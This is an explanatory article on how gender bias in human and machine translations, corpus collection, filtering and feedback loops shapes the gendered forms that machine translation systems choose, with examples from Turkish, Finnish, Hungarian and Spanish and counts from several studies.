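# How gender bias in translated web text passes into machine translation

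## What happens when a translation must state a gender that the original leaves open?

The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Turkish has one pronoun, "o", where English has "he", "she" and "it", so a Turkish speaker can talk about a doctor at length without indicating the doctor's gender. A translator working into English usually has to pick a pronoun. The English phrase "the doctor" doesn't specify gender either, and a translator working into Spanish has to choose "el doctor" for a man or "la doctora" for a woman.

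Translation software often has to state a gender that the original leaves open. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries to Google Translate could take either a feminine or a masculine translation. Google's products translate over a trillion words a month, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. Until late 2018, Google Translate turned the Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor", without indicating that "she is a doctor" was equally correct. It translated "o bir hemşire", the same sentence about a nurse, as "she is a nurse". The Turkish pronoun is the same in both sentences, so it can't explain the difference in gender. Researchers call this pattern gender bias in machine translation.

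### How languages differ in marking gender

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, sort languages into three groups by how much information about gender their grammar requires. In genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish, only a few basic words distinguish women from men, mostly kinship terms and forms of address (Finnish "sisko" is a sister and "veli" a brother). English is a notional gender language. It also has the pronouns "he" and "she" and a handful of nouns like "actress", but "the", "good" and "doctor" stay the same whether the doctor is a woman or a man. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish, Italian and Arabic, every noun belongs to a gender class, and articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs have to agree with it.

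A translation may have to mark gender in several words even when the original marks it in none. The Turkish sentence "o iyi bir arkadaş" describes someone as a good friend without using a gendered word. The English translation "she is a good friend" has one gendered word, "she". The Spanish "ella es una buena amiga" has four, and all four change if the friend is a man.

In *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, Siewierska found that 254 of 378 sampled languages make no gender distinction in their independent personal pronouns. English is among the 61 that make the distinction only in the third person singular. The sample counts languages, not speakers or how much is translated, but it shows that translating into English from a language without "he" and "she" is an ordinary situation that is not limited to Turkish.

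In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation*, the linguist Roman Jakobson linked the difficulty to what a grammar obliges a speaker to express. To translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the Russian noun has masculine and feminine forms. An English speaker might find the question "irrelevant or indiscreet", but nobody can say the Russian sentence without answering it. Jakobson added that the richer the context, the smaller the loss of information. Software that receives a single sentence can't read the next page or write to the author, as a human translator can.

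A translator usually has to state a gender in these cases, but can sometimes avoid it. The statistics blog StatsChat (2016) listed "they are a doctor" among the correct translations of "o bir doktor", and a French translator can sometimes replace "enseignant" or "enseignante", the masculine and feminine words for a teacher, with "le personnel enseignant", the teaching staff. The translator has to look for such wordings. A sentence that mentions more than one person also has more possible translations. "The professor helped the kid" has four Spanish versions if each person is masculine or feminine, and nine if the translator also allows the newer gender-neutral forms, "profesore" and "niñe".

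### How a neural system arrives at a gendered word

Parallel text is text in one language paired, sentence by sentence, with its translation in another. Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network that has learned from a large quantity of such pairs. The network takes in the source sentence, meaning the original, and builds the target sentence, meaning the translation, one word at a time. At each step it estimates, for every word in its vocabulary, how probable it is that this word comes next, given the whole source sentence and the target words already written. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.)

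To translate "o bir doktor" into English, a model has to choose a pronoun at the first word. It splits the probability between "he" and "she", with perhaps a little for "they". The pronoun "o" gives no reason to favour any of them, but the estimate depends on the whole source sentence, including "doktor". If most of the training examples about doctors paired the Turkish with an English "he", then "he" will tend to receive the larger share even before the word "doctor" appears in the output. In Spanish, the article usually comes before the noun. Once the model has produced "la", "doctora" becomes much more probable than "doctor", and feminine adjectives later in the sentence become more probable too, so the article can settle the gender of everything that agrees with it.

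Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, explains that a neural system translates an ambiguous word in the way that is statistically most probable given its training data. The training data therefore probably contributes to the bias, but Vanmassenhove warns that blaming data alone oversimplifies, because it leaves out the history and social injustices behind the data. Vanmassenhove adds that the model itself can strengthen patterns it has learned from the data.

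### Google's explanation and an older one

Google published its own account of the cause in December 2018. *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) says that Google Translate learns from "hundreds of millions of already-translated examples from the ..." and had historically returned one translation per query, even where both a feminine and a masculine form were possible. The model thereby "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed". It tended to use masculine forms for words like "strong" and "doctor" and feminine forms for words like "nurse" and "beautiful". A few days later, Johnson, an engineer on the product, wrote that the outputs tended to reflect "societal asymmetries". Both posts accompanied a new feature that displayed two gendered versions for some queries.

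In this explanation, the web examples make one form more probable and the system returns only the most probable translation, so a user who types the doctor sentence sees "he" every time and never "she". Neither post gave counts from the training data to support the word "replicated", so a reader could not tell whether feminine forms were about as rare in the output as in the examples, or rarer.

Concern about gender in machine translation is older than neural systems. Savoldi and colleagues noted in a 2021 survey that the problem was not new, citing work by Frank and colleagues from 2004. Thurmair (2006) gave "Anna Frank was a teacher" as an example of a gender difficulty that software for recognising proper names could help with. The case that drew wide attention came from Londa Schiebinger, a historian of science at Stanford University, who used Google Translate on Spanish newspaper interviews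 she had given and found that the English repeatedly called her "he". In the summer of 2012 she put the problem to Google and several language-processing experts at a workshop at Harvard. Schiebinger (2014) recalled in a column for *Nature* that they listened for about 20 minutes and then said, "We can fix that!" The Turkish doctor and nurse examples were circulating by 2016. Quartz later printed a longer list of translations of the same pronoun, in which the soldier, the president and the entrepreneur were "he" and the teacher, the nanny and the singer were "she".

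Schiebinger gave a simpler explanation than Google did. She wrote that the software defaulted to "he" because "he" was more common on the web than "she". She noted that the imbalance was shrinking, since the ratio of masculine to feminine pronouns in American English books had dropped from a peak of 4 to 1 in the 1960s to about 2 to 1. Overall frequency can explain a masculine default, the tendency to use masculine forms whenever gender is unstated, whatever the occupation. It does not explain the translation "she is a nurse", because a system that followed overall pronoun frequency would use "he" for nurses too. Explaining that translation requires an occupational stereotype, a link between a particular job and one gender, and therefore a cause that affects particular words.

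Hungarian also has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". Vanmassenhove reproduces ten short Hungarian sentences with their Google translations, based on a 2021 tweet by Dora Vargha. The translations use "he" for the person who is clever, reads, teaches, does research or earns a lot of money, and "she" for the person who is beautiful, sews, cooks, raises a child or bakes cakes. Each pronoun appears five times, so a count alone would miss the stereotype. The list was meant to illustrate a contrast and doesn't measure how often each pronoun appears in general, but it does show that a masculine default and a stereotype are separate patterns.

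Google Translate's technology has changed since Google gave its account. *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google was bringing its Gemini models into the service for text. Gemini is a large language model, a general-purpose system for generating text. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 papers, reports that such models learn mostly from text that has no paired translation. An explanation based on paired translations may therefore not apply to them. The pattern was still present in February 2025, when the reviewers entered two Finnish sentences with the neutral pronoun "hän" into Google Translate and DeepL, a rival service, and got back "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Nearly five years earlier, *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender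 Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) had announced feminine and masculine alternatives for Finnish.

### Open gender, stated gender and missing forms

Discussions of gender in machine translation often treat three problems as one, though they have different causes and need different tests. In the first, which the Turkish and Finnish examples show, the source leaves the gender open and the system supplies one. In the second, the source states the gender and the translation contradicts it. In the third, the system may have no suitable form for people who are neither men nor women.

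Machine translation can contradict a gender that the original makes clear. In an example from Vanmassenhove, Google Translate rendered the English sentence "my husband is a kindergarten teacher" into Dutch with "kleuterjuf", a word for a female kindergarten teacher. This kind of error can occur even when both languages mark the gender of the noun, as Italian and German do for "dancer". In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues give an Italian sentence in which a male speaker recalls wanting, since boyhood, to be a sexy dancer in a music video. When the sentence was translated into German in August 2024, DeepL and Google Translate made the dancer a woman, while ChatGPT and Gemini kept him a man.

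When a system mistranslates the husband, a test can count the error against a correct answer. When the original leaves the gender open, each translation is defensible on its own, including "He is a doctor" for "o bir doktor" and all ten Hungarian translations, so the bias becomes visible only across many sentences. Vanmassenhove argues that more balanced training data might help a system get the husband right, but that it would not by itself lead the system to offer both versions where both are correct.

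Whether a gender is open depends partly on how much text the system processes at once. Schiebinger's interviews contained several feminine mentions, so a human reader would have no doubt about her gender. But Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, and a sentence that begins "dijo que" ("said that") has no gendered subject. For software that translates each sentence separately, the gender there is open, even though the article as a whole settles it. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review, 118 also worked with sentences in isolation.

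For people who are neither men nor women, the problem is which words are available. English has the singular "they" and newer pronouns such as "xe", and some Spanish speakers write "elle es une buene amigue" for a friend outside the two traditional genders. *What about "em"?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) reports that commercial machine translation fails to handle such pronouns, and the 2025 review lists Amazon Translate, Bing, Google Translate and DeepL among the services that cannot translate them. Making a system more likely to choose "she" over "he" does not solve this problem. Vanmassenhove points to a shortage of text containing neutral and inclusive forms, which leaves a system few examples to learn from. Research has also been slow to address the problem, and 105 of the 133 papers treat gender as having two values.

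Even when the source leaves gender open, "bias" has more than one meaning. Johnson, in the 2020 post, defines it as making a gender choice in the translation that the source leaves unspecified. By that definition, a system that chose "he" or "she" for Turkish doctors by coin toss would be biased every time. Vanmassenhove defines gender bias as a skew that leads to systematic and harmful associations with a gender. The coin-tossing system would largely avoid such a skew, though it would still misdescribe many individual doctors. Johnson's definition suits a designer who wants to display both forms, while Vanmassenhove's suits the main subject here, which is why systems assign gender differently to doctors and nurses.

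A machine translation such as "he is a doctor" starts with human translators, who choose a gender one sentence at a time when the original leaves it open. Software collects their translations from the web, and training converts them into probabilities. Decoding then turns those probabilities into a sentence. A gender imbalance can stay the same, shrink or grow at any of these steps.

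## How does gender enter human translations, and how uneven is the result?

A translator putting "I am happy" into French has to choose between "je suis heureux", for a male speaker, and "je suis heureuse", for a female one, but the English sentence doesn't show the speaker's gender. The chosen form goes into the parallel text. Most translators probably have a good reason for their choice, but the reason seldom appears in the sentence pair.

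Sentences that leave someone's gender open are common. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) reports that about half of the source sentences in MT-GenEval, a test set for gender in machine translation, mention a person whose gender is left open and whom the test's makers had not marked.

### Knowledge, convention and guesswork

*Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way, 2019) points out that human translators rely on context to infer the speaker's gender. That context may lie outside the sentence. Someone translating a parliamentary speech can look up who gave it, and someone translating a news article may have seen the minister's first name two paragraphs earlier. If the speaker is a woman, "heureuse" is the correct French for "happy" in "I am happy", even though the English doesn't indicate her gender.

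Other choices follow the generic masculine, a convention by which Spanish, French and many other languages traditionally use masculine forms for people in general. The Spanish "profesores" can mean a group of male teachers or a mixed group, so a translator who uses it for "the teachers" does not necessarily believe they are all men. Saunders and Olsen (2023) observe in *Gender, names and other mysteries* that translations of profession nouns often follow this convention. Personal names are different because a name refers to a particular person, and readers expect the words that go with it to match that person's gender.

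Usage varies even within one language. *The Exacerbation of (Grammatical) Gender Stereotypes in English–Spanish Machine Translation* (Ondoño-Soler and Forcada, 2022) describes Spanish text as a mix of the traditional style and newer inclusive ones, such as the doublet "profesoras y profesores". Some female doctors call themselves by the masculine noun "médico", sometimes with a feminine article, "la médico".

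A translator who doesn't know a person's gender and has no convention to follow has to guess. That guess may well draw on the same associations between jobs and genders that later appear in machine translations.

These cases are hard to tell apart because the sentence and its translation can be identical in all of them. *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (Muller, Alastruey and colleagues, 2023) discusses an English headline about a shark that injured a "13-year-old" on a lobster dive in California. The Spanish translation calls the child "un niño de 13 años", a 13-year-old boy, and the Catalan one also has a boy, "un nen". The paper gives this as an example of a difference between languages that may come from bias in the translation itself, because other wordings would have left the gender open. That is possible, but the headline belongs to NTREX, a set of translated sentences from news documents,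 and a report about an injured child will normally say "he" or "she" within a few lines. If the article said "he", then "niño" was accurate. If it didn't, the translator may have used "niño" as a generic form or may have guessed.

The gender may also come from the original author rather than a translator. Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that training data often mixes original and translated text. Suppose a Spanish member of the European Parliament thanks a colleague as "la ponente", and the English version has "the rapporteur". In training an English-to-Spanish system, the English serves as the source even though the Spanish came first, so the feminine article looks like a translator's addition.

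### What is left after documents become sentence pairs

An English article might introduce Elena Ruiz as the head of a clinic and continue, "The doctor sees forty patients a day." A translator correctly writes "La doctora atiende a cuarenta pacientes al día". When the article and its translation enter a training collection, software cuts both into sentences and matches each English sentence with its Spanish counterpart. According to Ondoño-Soler and Forcada, such collections are usually bags of shuffled sentence pairs without context. The pair about the doctor is then separated from the pair that names Elena Ruiz, which could be anywhere among millions of others.

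Now suppose that nine other articles mention a doctor in the same way and that all nine doctors are men. Their translators write "el doctor", also correctly. None of the ten translators has expressed a view about doctors in general. But the shuffled collection no longer contains the facts that justified each choice. "The doctor" corresponds to "el doctor" nine times out of ten, so choices made about individual people now look like a rule about the word.

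Ondoño-Soler and Forcada indirectly tested how often real training sentences lack the evidence needed to choose a gender in translation. They took English–Spanish pairs from a training corpus, ten for each of the nouns "nurse", "engineer", "scientist", "researcher" and "lawyer", and reversed the gender of the Spanish noun and any words that agreed with it. Five professional translators, ten translation graduates and one student, who did not know about the reversal, judged whether the noun would be a correct translation in at least one context they could think of. One item rendered "scientists" as "las científicas" (women scientists) in a sentence about rising sea levels, which works if the previous sentence mentioned two women. When a participant accepts the reversed version, the English sentence presumably contains no clue that settles the gender.

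At least half of the sixteen participants accepted 39 of the 49 usable items (80%), but all sixteen accepted only six (12%). The figures differ so much because agreement was weak (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.26) and because one participant who couldn't think of a suitable context was enough to break unanimity. The true share of sentences without a clue is therefore uncertain, but clearly not negligible. Participants judged finished translations of five nouns rather than producing their own, so the results don't show how often professionals use the masculine by default, ask the client or look for a neutral wording.

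In a related study on a much larger scale, Saunders and Olsen searched two widely used collections, OpenSubtitles (film and television subtitles) and Europarl (proceedings of the European Parliament), for English sentences with French, German or Spanish translations. They kept the pairs that had a likely personal name on both sides and a gendered word grammatically attached to that name in the translation. In more than 80% of these pairs, the English had no form of "he" or "she". Pairs of this type made up 22.5% of the English–French subtitle data, but only 4.2% of the English–German.

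The 80% figure describes how often gendered words in a translation appear without an English pronoun to explain them, not how many people's gender was lost. The search treated any capitalised word that appeared on both sides as a possible name, which in Europarl often meant a country or an organisation. Saunders and Olsen also kept English sentences that indicate gender in another way, with words like "mother", though they found such words rare. When annotators checked samples without an English pronoun, they judged that the gendered word plausibly referred to the named person in fewer than a third of cases.

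A name is poor evidence of gender. In the English–French subtitles, "John" occurred with masculine words only 2.2 times as often as with feminine ones, partly because the gendered words near a name often describe somebody else. Even a pronoun can be ambiguous when a sentence is read without its context. Saunders and Olsen point out that in "The nurse finished his work", "his" may refer to a technician rather than the nurse if the previous sentence was "The technician left early".

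People who build test sets can avoid the problem by assuming that the source text contains all the relevant context, as *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) does. Under this assumption, any gender in the translation is arbitrary if the source has no gendered words. The assumption is sensible for a test, but it is often false for translations that people made from whole documents, and "la doctora" in the article about Elena Ruiz would wrongly count as arbitrary.

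### Counting masculine and feminine words

The count of gendered words that covers the most languages comes from Muller and colleagues at Meta. They started with a list of about thirty English nouns in three classes: masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). Native speakers translated the list into other languages, bringing the total to 55, and assigned each word to the class or classes that fit it in their language. The Gender-GAP software then counts the words of each class in a text and divides by the total number of words. "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count for "mother" but nothing for "nurse", because the list has no occupations.

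Muller and colleagues applied the method to three collections. Two of them, NTREX and FLORES, are test sets of English sentences with translations into many languages, which developers use to evaluate translation systems. The third, Common Crawl, is an archive of web pages, from which the researchers took 100,000 documents per language. It contains raw text rather than parallel text, but developers use it to build training data.

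| Collection | English: feminine | English: masculine | Average of languages: feminine | Average of languages: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTREX (news) | 0.166% | 0.203% | 0.180% | 0.224% |
| FLORES (Wikipedia-based) | 0.121% | 0.065% | 0.128% | 0.144% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.120% | 0.115% | 0.212% | 0.260% |

Masculine words are more common on average in all three collections. In NTREX, 30 of 45 languages lean masculine by more than the margin of error. The web average is roughly five masculine words for every four feminine ones, and English web pages are almost exactly balanced. Subject matter also makes a large difference. Lithuanian, for example, leans masculine in NTREX but feminine in Common Crawl.

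The FLORES figures can be compared across languages because the sentences have the same content in each. English has nearly twice as many feminine words as masculine ones, about 28 to 15. Spanish also has about 28 feminine words (0.104%), but it has about 54 masculine ones (0.201%), more than three times as many as English. Most of the extra masculine words probably appear where English has a neutral word, such as "parents" or "children".

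Part of that increase comes from the word list. Spanish "padres" means both "fathers" and "parents", and the software ignores context, so it can't distinguish the two meanings. In Vietnamese, it also counts "ba" as "father" when it means "three". Muller and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between languages because of such ambiguities and because languages divide text into words differently. Still, "padres" is a masculine form that translators used for a neutral English word, so the count reflects a real feature of the translations.

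Vanmassenhove and colleagues matched the sentences of Europarl with information about their speakers. Men spoke 67.39% of the sentences in the English–French data, and women spoke 32% to 33% in each of the ten language pairs studied. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) breaks the English–French data down by age. Women spoke 64% of the sentences from speakers in their twenties, but that group accounts for less than 1% of the data. Among speakers in their sixties, the women's share was 26%. A speaker's gender directly affects a translation when speakers describe themselves, as in "I am happy". But Europarl has few sentences in the first person singular, so a two-to-one ratio of male to female speakers doesn't imply the same ratio of masculine to feminine words.

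In *SeamlessM4T*, a paper on Meta's system for translating speech and text, Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023) counted English words only. Their list combines nouns like those in Gender-GAP with the forms of "he" and "she". They applied it to six evaluation sets and to the training data they had mined automatically for the system, and masculine words predominated in most of these datasets. Europarl and FLORES contained very few words from the list. They caution that a result for some thirty nouns may not carry over to other nouns, such as occupations.

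*Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent audit of parallel text that did include occupations. The team drew two random samples of 1,000 English–Spanish sentence pairs from each of four collections. In the Spanish text, they used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to find every noun and pronoun, decide whether it referred to a person and identify its grammatical gender. The model's answers were about 89% accurate on 100 sentences the team had annotated by hand. In the English text, they counted occurrences of 18 words such as "he", "woman" and "boys".

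Masculine words for people outnumbered feminine ones by about 4 to 1 in the Spanish side of Europarl and by 5 or 6 to 1 in news text. The English ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1 to 3.44 to 1. In one sample from CCAligned, a collection of about 15 million sentence pairs from the web, the English side had 16 masculine and 15 feminine words, and the Spanish side had 246 and 61. Derner and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because the methods differ greatly. The English method doesn't count "doctor", while the Spanish one counts "doctor" and "doctora". But "doctor" has no gender in English, so much of the difference in method reflects a difference between the languages. The Spanish sentences specify a gender for many people whose gender the English sentences leave open, and about four times out of five the form is masculine.

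The Spanish count also includes words whose grammatical gender is fixed, such as "la persona", which is feminine even when the person is a man. These made up 5.8% of the words for people, and about three quarters were feminine, so leaving them out would make the ratios even more masculine.

### The share for a particular word

Like the pronoun ratio that Schiebinger cited, these totals can't account for an occupational stereotype. That depends on how often translators used a masculine form for a given source word. Call this share m(w) for a source word w. The overall masculine share M is the average of these shares, with each word weighted by f(w), the fraction of all gendered translations that belong to it:

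M = Σ f(w) × m(w)

Very different collections can have the same M. Suppose a collection has 100 translations of "doctor" and 100 of "nurse". If half of each are masculine, M is 50%. If 90 of the translations of "doctor" and 10 of those of "nurse" are masculine, M is still 50%, but gender now depends strongly on the occupation. If 70% are masculine for both words, the collection has a large overall imbalance but no difference between the occupations, so a system could learn a masculine default from it but not an occupational stereotype.

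The near balance of English Common Crawl is therefore compatible with any amount of stereotyping. Gender-GAP counts words like "mother" and "husband", whose gender is normally the same in the original and the translation. It measures how often texts mention women and men, but not which gendered form translators choose for "engineer". Most audits address what Vanmassenhove calls coverage bias, where the data under-represents or misrepresents a gender, rather than social bias, where the language in the data carries stereotypes about gender roles.

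Ondoño-Soler and Forcada measured the shares of masculine and feminine forms for particular words in the corpus of about 154 million sentence pairs behind a freely available English–Spanish system. From 100 common English profession nouns, they derived 88 combinations of an English noun with a Spanish noun that has distinct masculine and feminine forms. For each combination, they collected between 300 and 1,000 sentence pairs and counted the forms. The masculine was more common in 86 of the 88. The table gives a selection.

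| English noun | Spanish forms | Feminine share in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | enfermera, enfermero | 63% |
| dancer (flamenco) | bailaora, bailaor | 59% |
| dancer | bailarina, bailarín | 38% |
| hairdresser | peluquera, peluquero | 29% |
| choreographer | coreógrafa, coreógrafo | 27% |
| cook | cocinera, cocinero | 21% |
| teacher | maestra, maestro | 11% |
| trainer | capacitadora, capacitador | 7% |
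| student | alumna, alumno | 4% |

Both patterns from Google Translate appear here. The masculine majority in 86 of 88 cases could support a masculine default, and the range of feminine shares, from 4% to 63%, could support a stereotype. But the shares don't consistently follow stereotypes. Few people think of students as male, yet "student" has the lowest feminine share in the table. The generic masculine probably explains this, since the counts combine singular and plural forms and Spanish writers regularly call a mixed class "alumnos". The shares also describe texts, some of which may be decades old, so they may not match the proportion of women in each job. Some of the choices in the corpus may not be human, since at least one of the sentence pairs the researchers inspected appeared to be machine-translated.

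Evidence from other languages is similar but less detailed. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, asked native speakers of German, Spanish and Hebrew to translate 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. The researchers then counted the masculine and feminine forms in about a million sentences per language from OPUS-100, a collection that includes subtitles, software documentation and the Bible. Masculine forms were much more frequent, especially for the occupations held mostly by men.

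Even the share for a particular word does not quite predict what a system will do with a gender-ambiguous source, because it can include sentences where the English reveals the gender. Some of the nurses in Ondoño-Soler and Forcada's sample appear in English sentences that also contain "she" or "her", so the feminine form follows from the source. The share among sentences with no such clue would be a better predictor. A simple count does not give that share, and the reversal test, with its range from 12% to 80%, gives only a rough idea of how large that group of sentences is.

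### Is the generic masculine a bias?

A defender of traditional usage can object to nearly all of these counts. On this view, "alumnos" for a mixed class is ordinary Spanish grammar and doesn't imply that the students are boys, so masculine words can't be counted as references to men. A system that translates "students" as "alumnos" would have learned Spanish correctly. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada give this objection some weight. They argue that researchers who read traditional text with inclusive expectations may "unfairly blame machine translation for gender biases", and they limit their own study to grammatical gender as it appears in the text.

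Derner and colleagues, by contrast, count the generic masculine plural as bias. They argue that it contributes to the under-representation of women and that naming both genders, as in "doctoras y doctores", has become the new standard. That last claim describes official guidelines better than it describes the text that translation systems learn from. Ondoño-Soler and Forcada found so few such pairs in their corpus that they dropped them from the analysis.

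The argument about under-representation is stronger, but it depends on how readers understand the masculine plural. A writer may intend "profesores" to include everyone, while a reader who is used to doublets takes it to mean only men. Muller and colleagues say that translating "they are professors" into French as "ils sont professeurs" may cause serious harm through the way it represents people, though the sentence is correct in traditional French grammar. People who agree on all the counts could still disagree about this, depending on whether they are describing what the writer meant or what the reader may conclude.

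Whether a writer uses "profesores" for men only or for a group of any gender, pairing it with "teachers" gives a translation system one more masculine example for "teacher". Ondoño-Soler and Forcada note that an isolated sentence often doesn't show whether its writer uses the masculine generically, so a system can't reliably separate generic uses from sentences about men. A convention that people apply mostly to groups and unknown persons can therefore make the system more likely to use a masculine form for a particular teacher, who may be a woman.

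Grammar also can't explain the 63% feminine share for "nurse". Under the traditional rule, a mixed group of nurses is "enfermeros" and a nurse of unknown gender is "un enfermero", so applying the rule would have pushed "nurse" towards the masculine, along with every other occupation. The feminine forms must come from people who knew that the nurses were women, or who assumed it.

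## What do automatic collection, filtering and quality scores add?

People who build translation systems usually collect translations with software, which finds them on the web, pairs them sentence by sentence and discards much of what it finds. Any of these steps could shift the balance between masculine and feminine forms, even if every translator had chosen the correct gender.

### From web pages to sentence pairs

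Collection begins with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves copies. Common Crawl, the archive in which Muller and colleagues counted gendered words, grows this way. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots dated December 2017 to February 2020. A crawl could skew the data by reaching more pages about men than about women. Muller and colleagues counted only words in the archive, so their counts can't show what the crawler missed.

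Software then works out which sentences are translations of each other. The older method first matches whole documents, such as the English and Spanish versions of a company's home page, and then aligns the sentences within them. ccMatrix ignores documents and uses a program called LASER to convert every sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists whatever their language. It then searches for the closest sentences in the other language and calculates a "margin score", which measures how much closer the best match is than other nearby sentences.

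The change of method could matter when the source sentence doesn't specify gender. The older method pairs "La doctora atiende a cuarenta pacientes al día" with "The doctor sees forty patients a day" because both sentences occupy the same place in two versions of one article. ccMatrix instead compares the English sentence with every Spanish sentence in the archive, which may include the same sentence with "el doctor". If LASER places the English "doctor" closer to the Spanish "doctor" than to "doctora", the masculine pair gets the higher score. This is a conjecture, since Thompson and colleagues did not measure gender.

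Removing duplicates could have a similar effect. For their analysis, Thompson and colleagues merged the pairs into groups of sentences that translate one another, starting with the highest margin scores. When a group contained several sentences in one language, they kept only the first. This and the removal of exact repeats cut 21.7 billion sentences to 6.4 billion. Most of the near-duplicates differed only in punctuation or capital letters. But "estoy contento" and "estoy contenta", both paired with "I am happy", would also fall into one group, and only the one with the higher score would be kept. A developer who applied the same rule to training data would lose one of the two correct forms in each such case, though there is no count of how often this happens.

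The last step is a filter that scores each remaining pair and drops those below a threshold. Researchers have measured a difference in scores between masculine and feminine forms, although on test sentences rather than a web crawl.

### Machine translations among the human ones

Free machine translation has been available online since late 1997, and many website owners publish its output. Thompson and colleagues grouped web sentences that were translations of each other and found that 57.1% of the sentences were in groups with three or more languages. Translations were worse in groups with more languages, with an average automatic quality score of 74.5 for two languages and 68.3 for eight or more. They concluded that machines had produced most of the translations in the larger groups.

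People also translate treaties and product manuals into many languages, so the 57.1% does not measure the share of machine translation. The inference that text found in many languages was machine-translated is strongest for languages with little web text. In the collection's ten smallest languages, the average sentence appeared in 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten largest.

The matching step may increase the share of machine translations in the collected text. Thompson and colleagues compared human translations with the output of five online systems and found that LASER scored the machine output as closer to the source, by about 2.8 percentage points on average. They suspect this is because LASER was itself derived from a small translation model. Ranking sentence pairs by such a score favors machine translations over human ones.

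Machine-translated text has become difficult to filter out. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) notes that the styles of different translation systems have converged, which leaves fewer traces for a detector to find. It lists CCAligned as a collection that contains machine-translated text. Derner and colleagues counted gendered Spanish words in CCAligned, so a translation system may have chosen some of the forms they found.

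### Can biased output become training data?

Suppose a clinic runs its English website through a translation service, which turns every "the doctor" into "el doctor". The clinic publishes the Spanish pages, a crawler saves them, and the next translation system learns from them as if a person had chosen the masculine form.

The loop strengthens a pattern only if the output is more skewed than the examples. Suppose human translators use the masculine for 70% of doctors. A system that also used it 70% of the time would add text with the same proportion, but a system that always returned its most probable translation might use it every time. If such output made up 30% of the next collection, the masculine share would rise to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%.

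In *Lost in Translation*, Vanmassenhove (2019) suggested that machine translation's overuse of dominant forms could be the underlying reason gender bias gets worse, but noted that no one had yet shown this empirically. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) still says only that machine-generated training data "might" cause bias. A few experiments have tested a single turn of the loop, but nobody appears to have followed gender in translation all the way from one system's output to the web and into the next system.

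The closest evidence comes from speech translation. In *On Knowledge Distillation for Direct Speech Translation*, Gaido, Di Gangi and colleagues (2020) trained a system to turn spoken English into Italian text, partly on translations produced by a text system, the "teacher". A speech system can use the voice as an unreliable clue to the speaker's gender. The teacher works from a transcript, which doesn't reveal the speaker's gender when a woman says "I am happy". For words that describe female speakers, the teacher produced the correct form 10.8% of the time and the wrong one 55.5% of the time.

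Gaido and colleagues subtracted wrong forms from correct ones for each gender, then used the difference between the results for men and women as a measure of bias. An earlier speech system that had no teacher scored 40.0, the teacher scored 92.0, and the student trained on the teacher's output scored 71.5. Further training on human translations lowered the student's score to 51.9. The bias passed from teacher to student, and the human translations removed only part of it. But the earlier system came from another study, so the teacher's output may not explain the whole difference between that system and the student.

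*Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable experiment with text. The teacher model was NLLB, Meta's translation system for 200 languages. The experiment tested how the models handle gender using WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun fixes the gender of a person named by occupation. Student models trained on one machine translation per sentence scored 49.2 for Swahili (teacher 52.9), 49.4 for Igbo (teacher 52.7) and 50.8 for Bambara (teacher 58.3). Training on ten varied translations per sentence recovered some of the loss in most cases.

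This is weak evidence of a loop. The students were about a twentieth of the teacher's size, which could lower their scores by itself. Swahili, Igbo and Bambara also have no separate words for "he" and "she", so a correct translation often doesn't show the person's gender. Guessing would score about 50.

Some experiments outside translation have trained models repeatedly on their own output. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) did this with a small language model that wrote professional biographies, and measured how differently it recognised the occupations of men and women. When the model continued the opening words of real biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the score rose to 18.8 by the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. In *Data Feedback Loops*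 (2022), an image-labelling system learned from its own labels for 16 rounds. For categories in which 20% to 40% of the people were women, it ended up labelling fewer than 10% as women.

Machine-made examples don't have to increase bias. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021) describes systems that learned from their own translations and became more accurate about gender. The developers balanced the source sentences between women and men and filtered the translations to stop errors from spreading. The source sentences stated the person's gender, so a filter could check whether the translation got it right. A filter can't do this for a sentence like "The doctor sees forty patients a day", which doesn't state the doctor's gender.

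### Quality scores that prefer the masculine version

Filters increasingly rely on quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation against its source text, without a human translation for comparison. Developers usually train these models to match human ratings.

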